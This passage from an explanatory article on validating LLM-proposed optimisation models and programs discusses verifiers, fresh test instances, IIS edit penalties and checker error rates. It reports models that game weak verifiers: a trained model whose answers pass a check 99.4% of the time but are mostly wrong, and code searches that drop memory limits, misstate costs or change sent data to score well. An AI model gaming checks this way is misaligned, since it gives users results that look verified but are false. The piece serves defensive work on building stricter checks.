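Moya and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a small model had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used audits of whether accepted answers were correct, 97.2% of answers were correct. Auditing only a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%. The model had learned the exploit from examples before this training, so the experiment shows how rewards amplify a known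 exploit, not how often a model discovers one.

### What to test beyond the reported checks

Fresh problem instances catch programs that fit only the cases used in the search. A program that prints (60, 40, 0) passes every check on the factory problem. If the orders change to 30 and 45, the right plan is (30, 45, 0), and the program fails. Some fresh instances should have no solution. With orders of 70 and 40 and a ceiling of 100, for example, a correct program reports that no plan exists.

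On their cloud-scheduling task, Cheng and colleagues used 30% of the recorded traces for feedback during the search and graded the final program on the full evaluation set. If that set included the feedback traces, a program that saved 10% on them and nothing on the others would show an average saving of 3%. Leaving the feedback traces out of the final grade keeps those savings from raising the average.

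An acceptance check should also cover requirements that the messages leave out, including ones that seem too obvious to write down. After a load-balancing program ignored most of a language model's parts, Cheng and colleagues added a rule that every part must have at least one copy. Similar rules for the other exploits would require all the data to arrive and the schedule to include every transaction.

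Finally, the checker should recompute the objective from the program's output. If the proposer halves the unit costs in the factory model, the solver reports a cost of 50 for the plan (60, 40, 0), but the plan costs 100 at the original unit costs. The checker must also take those original costs from its own copy of the problem, not from the submitted plan, or it will miss exploits like the misstated cloud price.

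### Preserving the objective value

ORLoopBench counts a repair as a full success only if the optimal value stays within 5% of the original, which for the factory means a cost between 95 and 105.

Cutting the first product's minimum from 60 to 50 passes this test, because the resulting plan, (50, 50, 0), also costs exactly 100, so a tighter tolerance wouldn't help.

The costs match only because the first two products cost the same to make. With unit costs c₁ and c₂, the correct model gives a cost of 60c₁ + 40c₂ and the wrong one gives 50c₁ + 50c₂, a difference of 10(c₁ − c₂). If the checker solves both models again with c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1, it gets 160 and 150, a gap of more than 6%. For linear models, the checker can make this test as thorough as we like by trying more unit costs, since two solvable models with the same lowest cost for every choice of unit costs must permit the same plans.

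Comparing constraints catches the error more directly, because the first minimum is 60 in one model and 50 in the other. But both comparisons need the original model. A benchmark has one because its creators deliberately broke a working model, while a user who had a correct model wouldn't need the search. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that recognising a solvable but wrong model requires an outside reference, which can be an objective value, a solution or a test of the specification.

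A specification test is usually the easiest of these to write. The factory's user knows the capacity and the two orders, so a few lines of code can check (50, 50, 0) against them and find the shortfall of 10.

Testing one plan can also miss errors. Suppose a machine can make at most 80 units of the first product, and the proposer omits this limit from the model. The model still returns (60, 40, 0), which meets every requirement. *SOVER* (2026) notes that different models can share the same best plan and value when a constraint is inactive, meaning that the best plan does not reach its limit. *OptArgus* (2026) adds that solver code can leave out a whole family of constraints and still reproduce the right value. A new instance exposes the error here too. If the first order rises to 90 and the ceiling to 150, the correct model has no solution, while the faulty one returns (90, 40, 0).

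### Penalising edits outside the conflict set

Ao and colleagues also try to discourage bad repairs during training. In both ORLoopBench and OptiRepair, the LLM loses 20 points of reward if it edits something outside the IIS, to prevent indirect fixes that hide the real error. The penalty is moderate. In ORLoopBench, leaving aside the terms for diagnosis and speed, a repair earns 50 points if the optimization model becomes solvable and loses 25 if it doesn't, so a successful edit outside the IIS would still earn 30.

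If the IIS is complete, no such edit can work because the members of the IIS still conflict, so the penalty discourages only wasted steps. If the reported list leaves out a member of the conflict, the penalty can also affect the choice between working repairs, for better or worse.

The factory example shows how the penalty can help. The printed IIS omits the third product's minimum of 0. If the model states that limit only once, a proposer could lower it to −10 and get the plan (60, 50, −10). This plan is absurd, but it costs exactly 100 and would pass the objective-value test. The penalty would count against the edit because the changed limit isn't in the IIS.

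The harm comes when the list omits the actual mistake. In ORLoopBench's "IIS-incomplete" errors, the list contains a valid constraint but not the mistaken bound that conflicts with it. In a system that allowed edits to bounds, the score would drop 20 points for correcting the bound but not for loosening the valid constraint.

Even a complete IIS may cover only part of the error. In OptiRepair, the saboteur can inflate the demand on one stage of a supply chain over many periods. If the current IIS includes constraints from only some of those periods, a model that corrects every period at once has to edit constraints outside the IIS.

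The penalty also doesn't distinguish between repairs inside the IIS, so raising the factory's ceiling and cutting the first minimum both avoid it. A search can use the same information more safely by including the bounds in the list and marking any edit outside the list for review, without changing the score.

(The pseudocode for ORLoopBench compares each edit with the IIS computed after the edit. A successful repair leaves no IIS, so this version would deduct 20 points from every successful repair. The main text refers to the current IIS, so the pseudocode may contain a slip.)

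### Limiting which code may change

Some loopholes disappear if the proposer can't edit the code that contains them. Cheng and colleagues saw more exploits with full rewrites, so they recommend starting a search with small edits to marked sections of the program.

In the task of placing language models on graphics processors, the rewrite that removed the memory limit should have crashed the program, but the new code caught the error and continued without a limit. In the data-transfer task, the proposer was meant to improve only the function that finds network paths, but a full rewrite also let it change which data the program sent.

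The restriction doesn't help with loopholes inside the marked section. Deleting the factory's second minimum, for instance, is a small edit to one constraint.

Restricting the proposer to small edits also reduces the variety of programs it can produce. A proposer that can edit only one function can't reorganise the data that the function receives or replace the method around it. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest moving to full rewrites when the search needs programs with a different structure, after removing any code that doesn't need to change. In another of their experiments, on the table-reordering task, searches that started every island from the best published program never scored above 0.74, while a search that started from structurally different programs reached 0.7755. This suggests that structure can matter, but the experiment varied the starting programs, not the size of the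 edits, so it gives only a rough idea of how much small edits might lower scores.

Moving the limits into the checker avoids part of this trade-off. If the checker holds the memory limit and calculates the memory each placement needs, the proposer can rewrite the whole program but cannot remove the limit.

### Loose and strict checks

A check can pass an incorrect program (false acceptance) or reject a correct one (false rejection). Making a check stricter usually reduces false acceptance and increases false rejection.

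*A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) divides the usual tests of optimisation models into those that compare the objective value with a reference and those that compare the model itself. Comparing values accepts the wrong factory repair and can also reject a correct model. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that states its profits in a different currency, which changes the objective value but not the best plan. Recomputing the objective from the plan solves this problem.

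Comparing the models themselves is stricter. In a case from *SemOPT* (2026), the reference model required only that the number of trucks not be negative, while the new model also required it to be a whole number. A structural comparison counted this as a mismatch, although the new model was valid and arguably better.

*ModelEquivBench* (2026) checks for both errors by determining exactly which plans each model permits. It reports three counts of each error: a successful run overstated a model's correctness in 49, 35 and 25 cases, and a structural comparison rejected a model that permitted the same plans as the reference in 25, 8 and 18 cases. Some of those rejections may have been right, since two models can permit the same plans but rank different ones as best.

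OptiRepair shows how a sensible check can reject correct repairs. Two of its five operational checks limit the variation in orders. For six of the ten error types, Ao and colleagues found that even a correct repair can leave large swings in orders, so they switched both checks off. They also confirmed that the intended repair for each problem passes the remaining checks, though another correct repair might still fail.

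This solution is hard to copy outside a benchmark because it depends on a record of which error the saboteur inserted, and a planner with a broken model has no such record. The alternative is to run every check and, when a less reliable one fails, inspect the plan rather than automatically reject it.

Setting a tolerance involves the same choice. For integer models, ORLoopBench lets Gurobi stop when its solution is within about 1% of the best possible value. A correct repair can therefore return a slightly different value from the original, and requiring exact equality would reject it. But the 5% tolerance is looser than the 1% gap requires.

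### Testing the checker

The way to find out how often a checker makes each error is to run it on programs already known to be right or wrong. The table does this for ten versions of the factory model, five of each. It compares four checkers:

- **Value:** the reported cost must be within 5% of 100.
- **Match:** the objective and constraints must be identical to the original's.
- **Plan:** the plan must meet the original requirements.
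- **Plan and fresh case:** the model must also report that no plan exists when the first order rises to 70.

| Version of the model | Plan and reported cost | Value | Match | Plan | Plan and fresh case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right: original | (60, 40, 0), 100 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Right: ceiling written as 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 200 | (60, 40, 0), 100 | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
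| Right: costs in cents | (60, 40, 0), 10,000 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Right: whole units only | (60, 40, 0), 100 | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Right: third minimum left to the solver's automatic bound | (60, 40, 0), 100 | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Wrong: both minimums 50 | (50, 50, 0), 100 | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Wrong: ceiling 110, second minimum 50 | (60, 50, 0), 110 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
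| Wrong: second minimum 36 | (60, 36, 0), 96 | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Wrong: no second minimum | (60, 0, 0), 60 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Wrong: no ceiling | (60, 40, 0), 100 | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| **False acceptance** | | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| **False rejection** | | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

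The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that the checker accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that it rejects. The value test has a high false acceptance rate, while the match test has a high false rejection rate. Testing the plan does better on both measures, and the fresh case catches the missing ceiling.

A perfect result on five programs is weak evidence. A checker that wrongly accepts 45% of incorrect programs would still reject five in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 rejections in a row. This calculation assumes that the test programs resemble the ones the search will produce, so exploits from earlier runs make especially good test cases.

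The labels need checking too. Ao and colleagues audited 1,200 automatically generated problems for ORLoopBench, and only 900 passed all four validation tests. In some of the 300 that failed, the supposed fix didn't make the model solvable.

The share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on how many wrong programs reach the checker, as well as on the checker's error rates. If 10 of 100 finalists are right, a checker with the plan test's error rates accepts all 10 of them and 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted programs are wrong. The user can lower that share by adding stricter checks, which is worthwhile if accepting a wrong program would do more damage than losing a few right ones.

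### When an acceptance check joins the messages

Telling the proposer why a program failed the acceptance check may well produce a better program, but it also makes the check a reported check, and later programs can be fitted to it. OptiRepair gives this feedback on its operational checks, so its final pass rate measures how many plans satisfy those checks after feedback on them. An independent test would need a criterion that the messages never mention, such as a limit on order sizes.

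Information can also leak without a message. If the search submits one program after another and stops at the first that passes, the acceptance check becomes part of the selection. With a false acceptance rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of ten independent wrong programs passes is about 40%. People can also leak information by changing the prompt or the scoring after they see which finalists failed.

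A user can limit this by reserving some unused instances for a single test of the chosen program. If that program fails and the user resumes the search with what they learned from the failure, the next candidate needs new instances.
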